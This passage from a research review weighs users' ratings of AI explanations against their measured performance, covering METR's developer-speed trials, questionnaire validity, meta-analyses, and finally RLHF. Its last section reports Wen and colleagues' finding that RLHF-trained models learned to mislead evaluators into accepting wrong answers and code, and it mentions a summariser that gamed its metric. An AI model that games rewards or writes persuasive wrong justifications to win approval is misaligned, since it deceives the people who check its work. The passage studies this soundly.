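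### Software developers' estimates of their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest evidence about real work, from a trial of AI coding tools run for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The trial bears on this subject only indirectly, because it concerns the benefit that people perceive from AI in general, not from explanations.

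The 16 developers worked on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Other contributors usually reviewed the finished code before it went into the project. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

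For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results correspond to:

- 76 minutes with AI, according to the developers' forecasts.
- 80 minutes with AI, according to their estimates after the study.
- 119 minutes with AI, according to the times recorded for each task.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Although the trial was small, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result, because they believed they had saved 20% of their time and even the lower end of the interval is a slowdown. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, forecasting that the work would take 39% and 38% less time, respectively.

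The developers also reported the recorded times themselves, backed by screen recordings of much of the work, so what they misjudged was the overall effect of AI. Nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who fixed a bug in two hours with AI could not know how long it would have taken without it. Professionals in many jobs face this problem. A loan officer, for example, never sees how she would have decided without the AI's reasons.

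### What METR has said since

METR (2025) worried people would take the result to mean that AI tools are not useful in general. The original paper had already warned against this and said that later models might speed up developers even in the same setting.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls these data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown, mainly because of who and what dropped out:

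- More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.
- Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to report the time spent on each task.

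The first two problems exclude the people and tasks likely to benefit most, so METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, adjusts for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speedup of about 20%, under assumptions chosen to favour large gains.

A belief in a 20% saving was clearly wrong in early 2025, but a saving of that size is well within the new interval for returning developers. If the belief is now correct, that is probably because the tools improved, not because developers became better at judging them. METR still considers developers' reports of very large speedups potentially unreliable.

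Self-reports and timed tasks can also give different results because they measure different things. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure how much more value AI helped them create, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard.

A developer may also be right about her own speed but miss the problems that fall on others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on the activity of 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

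### Small samples, prototypes and volunteers

A study in which 16 people each try both versions of a tool has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. The planners' study found no change in their acceptance or confidence, but it was too small to rule out modest benefits or harms. Jacobs and colleagues had enough participants to detect much smaller effects, but they recruited clinicians through an online advertisement and personal referrals, so their sample may not represent clinicians generally.

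In the prototype studies, no patient took the drugs that the clinicians chose, no nurse worked the shifts, and no company deployed the income model, so mistakes had no real consequences. Professionals might check more carefully when an error could hurt someone, or less carefully when they have a full day's work to finish. The developers had real tasks and reviewers and still misjudged the benefit, which suggests that real stakes alone don't make people's impressions accurate. But that was one trial of 16 people, and it did not vary the stakes.

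Longer use could also change the results. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study in which 156 nurses used a scheduling system with SHAP explanations in practice. Scheduling time and errors fell substantially, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. The study compared the periods before and after the nurses started using the whole system, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the automatic schedules.

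Who volunteers for a study can distort its ratings and results in different directions. METR's trial lost enthusiasts because it required them to give up AI for some tasks. A bank that asked for volunteers to try an explanation tool would probably attract enthusiasts, who might rate it higher than the officers who would later have to use it. Random assignment among the volunteers would give a fair estimate of the tool's effect on them, but not on colleagues who didn't volunteer.

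## What explanation questionnaires measure

Much XAI research evaluates explanations by asking users how satisfied they are, according to a review by Lopes and colleagues that Shymanski et al. cite. Psychologists judge a questionnaire by whether people answer it consistently and whether their scores are related to what it is meant to measure. People answer the common XAI questionnaires fairly consistently, but researchers have seldom checked whether people with higher scores also understand the AI better or make more accurate decisions.

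### How researchers built the questionnaires

Hoffman and colleagues based the Explanation Satisfaction Scale on qualities that earlier research had linked to good explanations, such as completeness and sufficient detail. They wrote nine statements and asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details confused many of them, so Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. *Features of Explainability* (2022) words one of the remaining eight as "This explanation of how the app works seems complete."

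This checked content validity, or whether the statements cover what they should. The judges were mostly researchers and engineers, not the people who would use the explanations. On an index from −1 to 1, their average agreement was 0.43 among those with doctorates and 0.60 among computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 0.50.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight students and junior researchers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of technologies such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant. Even a larger sample would show only that people notice obviously poor explanations. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but Baer and colleagues describe it as widely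 used but not psychometrically validated.

Researchers also reword the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) replaces "app" with "trained model", which changes little. *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) shortens the statement that the explanation shows how accurate the system is to "The explanation was accurate enough", so participants rate the accuracy of the explanation instead of the AI's. Scores from two studies that name the same scale may therefore not be comparable.

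Holzinger and colleagues adapted the ten statements in their System Causability Scale partly from a widely used usability questionnaire. Users rate, among other things, whether they understood the explanation, could adjust its level of detail and received it in time. A loan officer, for example, can judge the last two from using the screen, even if she doesn't understand the model.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most common trust questionnaire in AI research in 2000, for use with automated machines. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality Grounded in Psychometric Theory* (2024), they used factor analysis, which groups statements that people answer alike, and involved non-expert users. Seven of the 12 statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues ran the first comprehensive check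 of this questionnaire for AI in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). They cite an estimate that in more than half of publications on trust in AI, researchers change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, usually without checking them again.

Some researchers use a single statement instead. Truss and colleagues, for example, used one to ask whether people understood how a model works. Scharowski and colleagues consider single statements less suitable for complex attitudes. Different researchers may also use the same word to mean different things. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), "understandability" meant that people understood the phrasing of the explanation, and the researchers included it mainly to identify participants with poor English. A designer who saw only the label could wrongly conclude from a high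 score that people understood the AI.

Newer questionnaires come with more statistical checks:

- *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) reports a factor analysis and a comparison of people's answers with quantitative metrics.
- *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) introduces two scales, with eight and nine statements, for how well people understand the facts that a model uses.
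- Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, measure how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they need.

The second paper reports a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together as the questionnaire's designers intended. A loan officer's answers could fit that pattern even if she had misunderstood what "credit history length" means in the model.

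### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives consistent results. For questionnaires, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer the statements alike and when there are more statements. If *k* is the number of statements and *r* the average correlation between them, then

alpha ≈ *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 between the eight statements in their scale. These figures seem inconsistent, because an average correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of about 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 would require an average correlation of 0.43. Hoffman and colleagues do not state whose answers they used.

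Alpha also depends on who answers and what they have seen. Scharowski and colleagues found alphas of 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements among people who had watched either a reliable AI or an obviously faulty one. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports only 0.73 and 0.68 for a German trust questionnaire. Participants who see very different systems give more varied ratings, which tends to raise alpha.

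Convergent validity means that a questionnaire agrees with other measures of the same or a closely related thing. Scharowski and colleagues showed each of 1,485 people in the United States two of four videos. In the videos, a chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or made mistakes, such as claiming that the sky is brown, and a self-driving car either drove safely or did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. People's trust scores correlated at 0.85 with their scores on a separate questionnaire about trust in the particular situation.

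A questionnaire has discriminant validity if what it measures can be told apart from what other measures capture. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which this clearly failed. An AI had marked online shopping reviews as fake or genuine, and 166 people compared a written explanation with one that highlighted words in the review. They rated six qualities, using two or three statements for each. Answers about the same quality were consistent with one another (alphas from 0.71 to 0.88). But the estimated correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability and 0.96 between trust and decision support, so people had in effect given the same opinion on supposedly different qualities.

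One of the statements about decision support was "The explanation helped me make a better decision." The study did not assess anyone's decisions, so a high score means only that people believed the explanation helped. The question format may also have raised the correlations, because someone who preferred the written explanation could choose it for every statement.

Criterion validity is how well a questionnaire score predicts the outcome it is meant to stand for. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 out of 7 when it was reliable and 2.00 when it was faulty. For the car, the averages were 4.10 when it was reliable and 2.06 when it was faulty. The questionnaire therefore distinguished trustworthy from untrustworthy AI, at least when the mistakes were glaring. The experiment did not measure whether people with higher scores would rely on the AI, which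 they leave to future research.

The relevant check on an explanation questionnaire would be to compare its scores with users' tested understanding or decision accuracy, but such comparisons are uncommon. Silva and colleagues tested a questionnaire with 286 people and found that its scores correlated with measures of both trust and performance.

Scharowski and colleagues also question how researchers calculate trust scores. Jian and colleagues had found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, so many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all 12 answers. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70, and a statistical model that separated trust from distrust fitted their data better than one with a single attitude, although one measure of its fit was 0.103, when their target was below 0.06. If the distinction holds, researchers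 may not be able to tell from a single average why a score is low. A low score could come from a new officer who has no basis for trusting the credit model, or from an experienced one who distrusts it after several bad recommendations.

### Why people's answers agree

The high correlations in the fake-review study are consistent with a halo effect, in which people's general impression of something influences how they rate its specific qualities. An officer who likes a tidy screen may agree that the explanation is complete, useful and trustworthy without considering each quality separately. Her answers would be very consistent with one another but reveal little about her decisions. Baer and colleagues' satisfaction statements showed this pattern, correlating strongly with one another but at most weakly with accuracy.

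Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others want to please the researcher, as one of Rollwagen and colleagues' interviewees may have done. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has no safeguard against either tendency. Hoffman and colleagues dropped its only negative statement, which was confusing, so a person who agrees with all eight remaining statements gets the highest possible score.

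Adding negative statements helps, but Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook or misread negative wording, which could make trust and distrust look more separate than they are. The same problem could apply to the fake-review study. Mental effort was the only quality clearly distinct from the rest, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35, and its two statements were the only ones for which choosing an explanation counted against that explanation.

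The timing of the ratings also affects what they measure. Two of the eight satisfaction statements are about whether the explanation shows users how accurate the system is and whether it lets them judge when to trust it, and users can be wrong about both. A loan officer who has not yet seen which borrowers repaid can only report her impression. Ratings collected after feedback are better informed, but they may partly duplicate the test score, which the researcher already has.

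### Noise in the performance test

A weak correlation between ratings and performance can also come from the performance test. Someone who answers ten questions may do well or badly by luck, and this noise makes any real relationship look weaker. Psychologists call the effect attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the test).

Suppose that officers' satisfaction and decision accuracy have a true correlation of 0.5. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, and a short decision test has a reliability of only 0.4. The researcher would then expect to observe

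0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

With 40 participants, a correlation of 0.30 is not quite statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.06), so a researcher might report that ratings and accuracy were unrelated. A test four times as long, with questions of similar quality, would have a reliability of about 0.73 and raise the expected correlation to 0.40.

The bank wants to know officers' real accuracy, but luck affects their scores on a short test. Noise in the questionnaire makes it less useful to the bank, while noise in the test does not. In this example, ratings would correlate with real accuracy at 0.5 × √0.9, or about 0.47.

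Part of the reported gap between ratings and performance probably comes from noisy tests. For Baer and colleagues' experiment with misplaced heatmaps, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the 20-question test from the average and spread of the scores, assuming that all questions are equally hard. The estimate is about 0.85 for the group with fully correct explanations, 0.67 for the group with 85% correct explanations, and 0.29 and 0.21 for the other two. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.44 in the first group, 0.39 in the second, and 0.22 in the last. Most of the correlations measured in the group with 85% correct explanations were well below 0.39, so noise in the test doesn't explain the whole gap, although single statements are usually less reliable than 0.9 and the groups were small.

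The formula also assumes that errors are random, but a halo effect pushes all of a person's answers in the same direction, which raises alpha. A questionnaire with a high alpha may therefore be reliably measuring a general impression, and a longer performance test would not change that.

### Differences between people and differences between designs

Most of these correlations compare people. They show whether users who give higher ratings also do better. A bank choosing between two explanations needs a different comparison, which is whether the explanation with the higher average rating also leads to more accurate decisions. The two can give opposite answers, as in this example with invented numbers for six officers:

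| | Design C, rating | Design C, accuracy | Design D, rating | Design D, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer in the group | 3 | 70% | 2 | 80% |
| Second officer | 4 | 75% | 3 | 85% |
| Third officer | 5 | 80% | 4 | 90% |
| Average | 4 | 75% | 3 | 85% |

Within each group, officers who give higher ratings are always more accurate. But design C has the higher average rating and leads to worse decisions. A researcher who pooled all six officers would find a correlation of only 0.13 and might conclude that ratings are almost useless for predicting accuracy.

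A group's average rating can reflect its accuracy even when individual ratings don't, because random differences between people largely cancel out. In a group of 50, the random error in the average rating is about a seventh of the error in one person's rating. In most of Baer and colleagues' groups, a person's rating barely tracked their own accuracy, yet the two groups with the least correct explanations had lower average accuracy and fewer people who said they understood the AI.

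Averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias shared by everyone who sees a design. If polished text makes all officers feel that they understand the model, the average rating will be too high however many officers the bank asks. Even a very reliable questionnaire may therefore be misleading when one design looks better than the other, while a small, noisy one may be good enough to compare two designs with similar wording and appearance.

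Ratings can also fail to distinguish explanation designs. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), 96 people rated an AI agent and their practice with it after receiving actionable explanations, placebic ones or none. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice (*p* = 0.504), satisfaction with the agent (*p* = 0.851) or the explanatory power they saw in it (*p* = 0.213). With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences. Shymanski et al.'s larger experiment on retirement benefits better shows the difference between comparing individuals and comparing designs, because satisfaction with the practice was related to individual errors but did not reliably separate useful explanations from empty ones.

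Choosing a design requires a comparison between designs. A comparison between people helps with other decisions, such as which officers need more training. Researchers can report the comparison between people far more easily, because an experiment with 200 people has 200 data points for it but may have only two or three designs, and a correlation across three designs means very little. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations* has average ratings for 30 explanations, enough for a correlation of this kind, but it relates satisfaction to other ratings, such as completeness and trust, not to decisions.

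### Reported trust and delegated decisions

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues compared people's reported trust with their behaviour. They asked 360 people in the United States and Britain to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and 88.8% of them had little or no knowledge of mushrooms. An AI model was right about 80% of the time. Participants first practised on five mushrooms with SHAP charts and feedback. About half could change a mushroom's features and see how the prediction changed, while the rest saw a fixed chart.

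People then rated the explanations and chose one of five statements, from "I distrust the model" to "I trust the model". For each of 20 new mushrooms, they could decide themselves or delegate the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction. They earned 15 points for a correct answer. For a wrong one, some lost 10 points and others lost 25. After each decision, they learned whether it was right. At the end, they rated their trust again.

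People delegated 35% of the decisions. They were wrong 44.8% of the time when they decided themselves, compared with 19.67% when the AI decided for them. With the higher penalty, someone who delegated every decision would have earned 140 points, while someone who made every decision at the participants' average accuracy would have lost about 58. The trust people reported rose by the end, even though they had made most of the decisions themselves.

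Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that reported trust and trust shown in decisions are "two fundamentally different aspects of trust". Their data support a weaker version of this claim. They converted the trust rating into a number to compare it with the share of decisions people delegated, but the two have different units, so a difference in their levels doesn't show that people acted against their stated trust. Before the test, most people had chosen one of the two moderate answers, a tendency to trust or a tendency to distrust, which is compatible with delegating about a third of the decisions.

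A correlation between the two measures would be better evidence. The paper does not report one, but its analysis of the final ratings allows a rough estimate. How much people had delegated explained only about 1% of the variation in final trust that remained after accounting for the experimental conditions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. Measurement error could reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to that level only if the product of the two measures' reliabilities were about 0.05. A single question with five possible answers is a noisy measure, but probably not noisy enough to explain such a low correlation.

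The analysis uses the trust rating from after the test, when people had already seen how well they and the AI did. A bank would want to know whether officers' earlier ratings predict how they will use the system, but the paper does not report that relationship. People's final points correlated at 0.35 with the share of decisions they had delegated and at 0.18 with their trust afterwards. Delegation was more closely related to points than trust was, partly because delegating to a more accurate AI earned points directly.

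The experiment can't show whether trust ratings would identify the better design, because it found no clear difference between the designs. Neither the adjustable charts nor the size of the penalty significantly changed how much people delegated, and satisfaction was similar with both kinds of chart. Delegation is also an unusual test of trust, since some people may have kept the decisions because they wanted to do the task themselves. A loan officer normally doesn't delegate the decision, but sees the AI's recommendation and then decides whether to follow it.

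## Pooled results across many studies

Most experiments on AI explanations are too small to show precisely how closely ratings track performance, but pooling many studies gives a better estimate. Usability researchers, who study how well people can use computer systems, pooled studies before most experiments on AI explanations took place and found a weak positive relationship between ratings and performance. Researchers have since pooled experiments on AI explanations too, mainly to estimate how much the explanations improve decisions.

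### Ratings and performance in usability research

Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, distinguished how much users like a system from how well they perform with it. They examined 57 published studies and found that users preferred the design they performed better with in about three quarters of cases, according to Hornbæk and Law's *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007). If preference were unrelated to performance, the two would agree about half the time.

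A designer who followed users' preferences would therefore usually pick the design that people perform better with, but would pick the worse one about a quarter of the time. The figure doesn't measure how much performance would suffer in those cases, because Nielsen and Levy recorded only whether preference and performance favoured the same design. The original papers gave too little statistical detail for a standard meta-analysis.

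To measure how strongly effectiveness (such as accuracy), efficiency (such as speed) and satisfaction (such as preference) are related, Hornbæk and Law asked for the raw data of 386 studies published between 2003 and 2005 and obtained usable data for 73. They calculated the correlations between these measures in each study, then averaged them, giving more weight to larger studies.

| Measures | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
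|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.16 means that satisfaction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness. If both measures follow bell curves and we pick two users at random, the more satisfied one will be the more effective one about 55% of the time. However, effectiveness and efficiency, which both measure performance, were also only weakly related. Some of the gap between ratings and accuracy may therefore arise because any two measures of how well people use a system tend to differ.

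The two results differ but don't conflict, because Nielsen and Levy compared designs, while Hornbæk and Law mostly correlated the results of individual users, which vary more at random. Under the same bell-curve assumption, agreement in three quarters of comparisons would correspond to a correlation of about 0.7 across designs. That conversion is rough, and the designs in published comparisons may differ more clearly than two versions of a bank's explanation screen.

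The timing of the rating also matters. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) analysed 90 usability tests. According to the summary on Sciweavers, a listing of research papers, correlations between measures were 0.44 to 0.60 with satisfaction ratings for each task, but 0.16 to 0.24 with a single rating for the whole test. Hornbæk and Law often had only one satisfaction rating per interface, which may be why their average was so low.

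Asking loan officers to rate the AI's explanation after every case may help a bank less than ratings helped in usability tests. Someone who can't find the right menu usually knows that she has failed, and her rating can reflect it, but a loan officer who accepts a wrong recommendation has no such signal. The usability figures may therefore overstate how well ratings of AI explanations track the accuracy of decisions. Hornbæk and Law also found that users' perceptions of something generally did not correlate with objective measures of the same thing, much as rated understanding often doesn't match tested understanding.

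### The effect of explanations on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants chose between predefined answers, and separate groups received different kinds of help. The analysis left out experiments in which people predicted a model's output (forward simulation), so its results concern decision accuracy.

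| Comparison | Participants | Pooled effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | about 4,600 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | about 7,700 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the first effect would add about 8 points and the second about 1.4. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice, as Haag also concludes. In an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that adding explanations had a similarly small effect, which was not statistically significant.

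Neither comparison shows whether people given explanations outperform the AI alone. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meal decisions, they did not. A bank deciding whether to keep its officers in the process would also need that comparison.

An effect of 0.09 is too small for most individual experiments to detect. Two groups would need about 1,900 people each for an 80% chance of finding it, but Palod and colleagues had only 25 in each. When an experiment that small does find a statistically significant effect, it will probably overestimate the size of the benefit.

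The pooled benefit of adding explanations to AI advice was larger in experiments with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated the risk that flaws in each experiment had biased its results, for example because the researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups or because they excluded people afterwards. The benefit was 0.05 in the 17 low-risk experiments, 0.11 in the 12 that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four high-risk ones, and these differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). Without the high-risk experiments, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06).

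The true benefit may therefore be smaller than 0.09. But the high-risk estimate comes from at most four experiments, and the comparison with no help did not show the same pattern, since the effect there was larger in low-risk experiments (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

### Differences between types of explanation

Haag also compared three types of explanation, each added to AI advice:

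- Explanations that show which facts counted most, such as SHAP charts, had an effect of 0.11.
- Explanations that show similar examples had an effect of 0.07.
- Counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02.

Only the first effect was significantly different from zero, but the three did not differ significantly from one another (*p* = 0.49). Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the data support the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet shown a difference. The confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals and from −0.14 to 0.27 for examples, so either type could be moderately helpful or moderately harmful. The counterfactual category also includes Anchor rules. Still, the pooled result does not support the claim, made on thin evidence by Chae and colleagues and by Cau and Spano, that counterfactuals are especially good for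 accuracy.

A meta-analysis of accuracy also can't show when two explanations lead to the same accuracy but very different numbers of missed AI errors. Haag included Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment but counted only the explanations that used examples. Adding the ingredient lists would have changed the pooled result little, because people were about equally accurate with both formats, even though they missed more of the AI's errors with the lists.

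Other experiments in the analysis also suggest that explanations can lead people to accept AI advice when they shouldn't. In an investment game by Bauer and colleagues, people decided whether to invest in borrowers. Explanations changed how they weighed the information, which sometimes led them to rely too much on wrong predictions and do worse than people who saw only the predictions. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not the explanations were accurate.

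When Haag removed five unusual results, the share of variation between results that was not due to chance fell from 50% to 15%. If explanations rarely change overall accuracy, a weak correlation between ratings and accuracy across designs would be unsurprising, because accuracy would vary little. Comparing ratings with overreliance and underreliance separately would be a more informative test.

### How often researchers measure ratings and results

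*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 papers that report experiments with users and records what the researchers measured. A paper can count in several rows of this table.

| What researchers measured | Papers (of 107) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 51 (48%) |
| Acceptance of the AI's advice | 37 (35%) |
| Task performance | 35 (33%) |
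| Perceived quality of the explanation, including satisfaction | 28 (26%) |
| Recognition of the AI's errors | 7 (7%) |

Researchers measured trust more often than performance, and they rarely measured whether people noticed errors. The totals don't show how many papers measured both trust and task performance, which could be anywhere from none to 35. Another 19 papers measured understanding of the AI, but that category combines people's ratings of their own understanding with tests of it, so the review can't show how often the two agree.

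Reinhard and colleagues found that explanations consistently made systems seem more transparent and easier to understand. Task performance improved in some studies but stayed the same or declined in others, which their authors attributed to causes such as too much information. In some studies, explanations made people worse at spotting errors even though overall performance rose.

This fits the idea that explanations improve people's impressions more reliably than their decisions. But Reinhard and colleagues summarised the findings in words and did not pool effect sizes, so their review can't show how much larger the effect on impressions is. They also searched only 20 journals and conferences, then added papers they found through citations.

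Neither this review nor Haag's meta-analysis pools the correlation between ratings and accuracy. Haag also could not test whether users' trust influenced the benefit of explanations, because most of the studies did not report suitable measures or differed too little. Without a pooled correlation, we can't say whether ratings of AI explanations correlate with performance more or less strongly than the 0.16 that Hornbæk and Law found for satisfaction with other software, or whether the relationship is stronger for experts, easily checked tasks or particular questionnaires. The correlations in individual experiments range from almost nothing to about 0.4, and noisy performance tests lower some of them more than others.

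Calculating a pooled figure would probably require each participant's ratings and scores, because papers often report only group averages. Hornbæk and Law had to request such data from researchers, of whom 48% replied and 24% sent data.

### Publication bias, selective reporting and mixed tasks

Publication bias arises when studies with significant results are more likely to be published, which makes pooled effects too large. Haag looked for it with Egger's test, which checks whether less precise experiments report larger effects, as they would if small experiments that found no effect had stayed unpublished. The test showed no sign of bias in the comparison with AI advice alone (*p* = 0.52), but it can't rule bias out, because it would miss a bias that affected large and small experiments equally.

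Hornbæk and Law's correlations are less exposed to this problem, because usability papers rarely reported correlations between ratings and performance, so journals could hardly have selected studies for them. The result may still be biased, because four fifths of the studies supplied no usable data, and researchers who keep and share their data may also run more careful studies.

Selective reporting happens within a study when a team measures trust, satisfaction, confidence and accuracy, then emphasises whichever improved. Haag's ratings of bias only partly accounted for this. Experiments whose only weakness was the lack of a published analysis plan still counted as low-risk, because many research fields don't expect one. Even the estimate of 0.05 from low-risk experiments could therefore be too high.

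Selective reporting could also exaggerate the gap between ratings and accuracy. It is more surprising when people prefer an explanation that misleads them than when they prefer one that helps, so researchers may be more likely to report it. None of these pooled analyses can show how often this happens.

The averages are hard to apply because they combine different tasks. The experiments in Haag's analysis include predicting incomes, judging the fat content of meals and answering law school questions. The AI's accuracy also matters, but Haag lacked the data to examine it. Many of the experiments that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed did not use a working AI system, and most took place online. A bank could take 0.09 as a rough first guess at what explanations would add for its officers, but the pooled figures don't show whether the explanation its officers rate highest would add more or less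 than that.

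## Training language models on human approval of their justifications

People's ratings also influence how language models write, because developers train models to earn human approval, meaning people's judgement that an output is correct or good, whether or not it is. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained to predict human judgements, scores highly. If people approve wrong answers that come with convincing justifications, this training may reward convincing justifications as well as correct answers.

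### How RLHF works

Suppose a bank has a language model that answers loan officers' questions about long application files and justifies each answer. The bank could train it with RLHF in four steps:

1. It starts with a model that already writes passable answers, usually because earlier training taught it to imitate examples.
2. Officers judge some of the model's outputs. They pick the better of two answers, or say whether a single answer is right.
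3. The bank trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict the officers' judgements.
4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model is necessary because step 4 uses far more judgements than people could give. When officers compare pairs of answers, the reward model usually gives each answer a score *r* and predicts that they will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

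1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*B − *r*A)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that officers prefer A, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities in this process.

| Quantity | What determines it | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A known answer, or careful experts without a time limit | Whether the file really shows two late payments |
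| Human approval | A person with limited time | Whether the officer accepts the answer after reading the justification |
| Predicted approval | The reward model | How likely the reward model thinks the officer is to accept it |

Step 4 directly raises only predicted approval, so a model sometimes finds outputs that score highly but look bad to people. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries. People can reject such outputs as soon as they see them.

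The problem is harder to notice when people and the reward model share a weakness, because human approval rises along with predicted approval even if correctness does not. If officers tend to accept justifications that contain statistics, a reward model trained on their judgements will score such justifications highly. The language model will then use statistics more often, and officers will accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

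The symbols from the worked example with two explanation designs show when this is likely. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, and *a* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, then

approval = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

Accepting more wrong answers lowers decision accuracy but raises approval. Suppose half of the answers are right, and officers accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 60% overall. If the model gets 60% of answers right, approval rises to 64%. If it instead makes its wrong answers convincing enough for officers to accept 50% of them, approval rises to 65%.

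If officers accepted 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the same gain in correctness would add eight points to approval, and the same increase in accepted wrong answers would add only five. If officers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, *a* equals *w*, and being right more often doesn't raise the model's approval. Which change training produces also depends on how hard each one is for the model to learn.

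### An experiment with reading questions and code

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the coding task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small for a language model.

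The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with its own reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of reading question. The other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. In the coding task, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest of the problem's tests, with no learned reward model.

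People then judged outputs from each model before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the coding task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

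| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Coding, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

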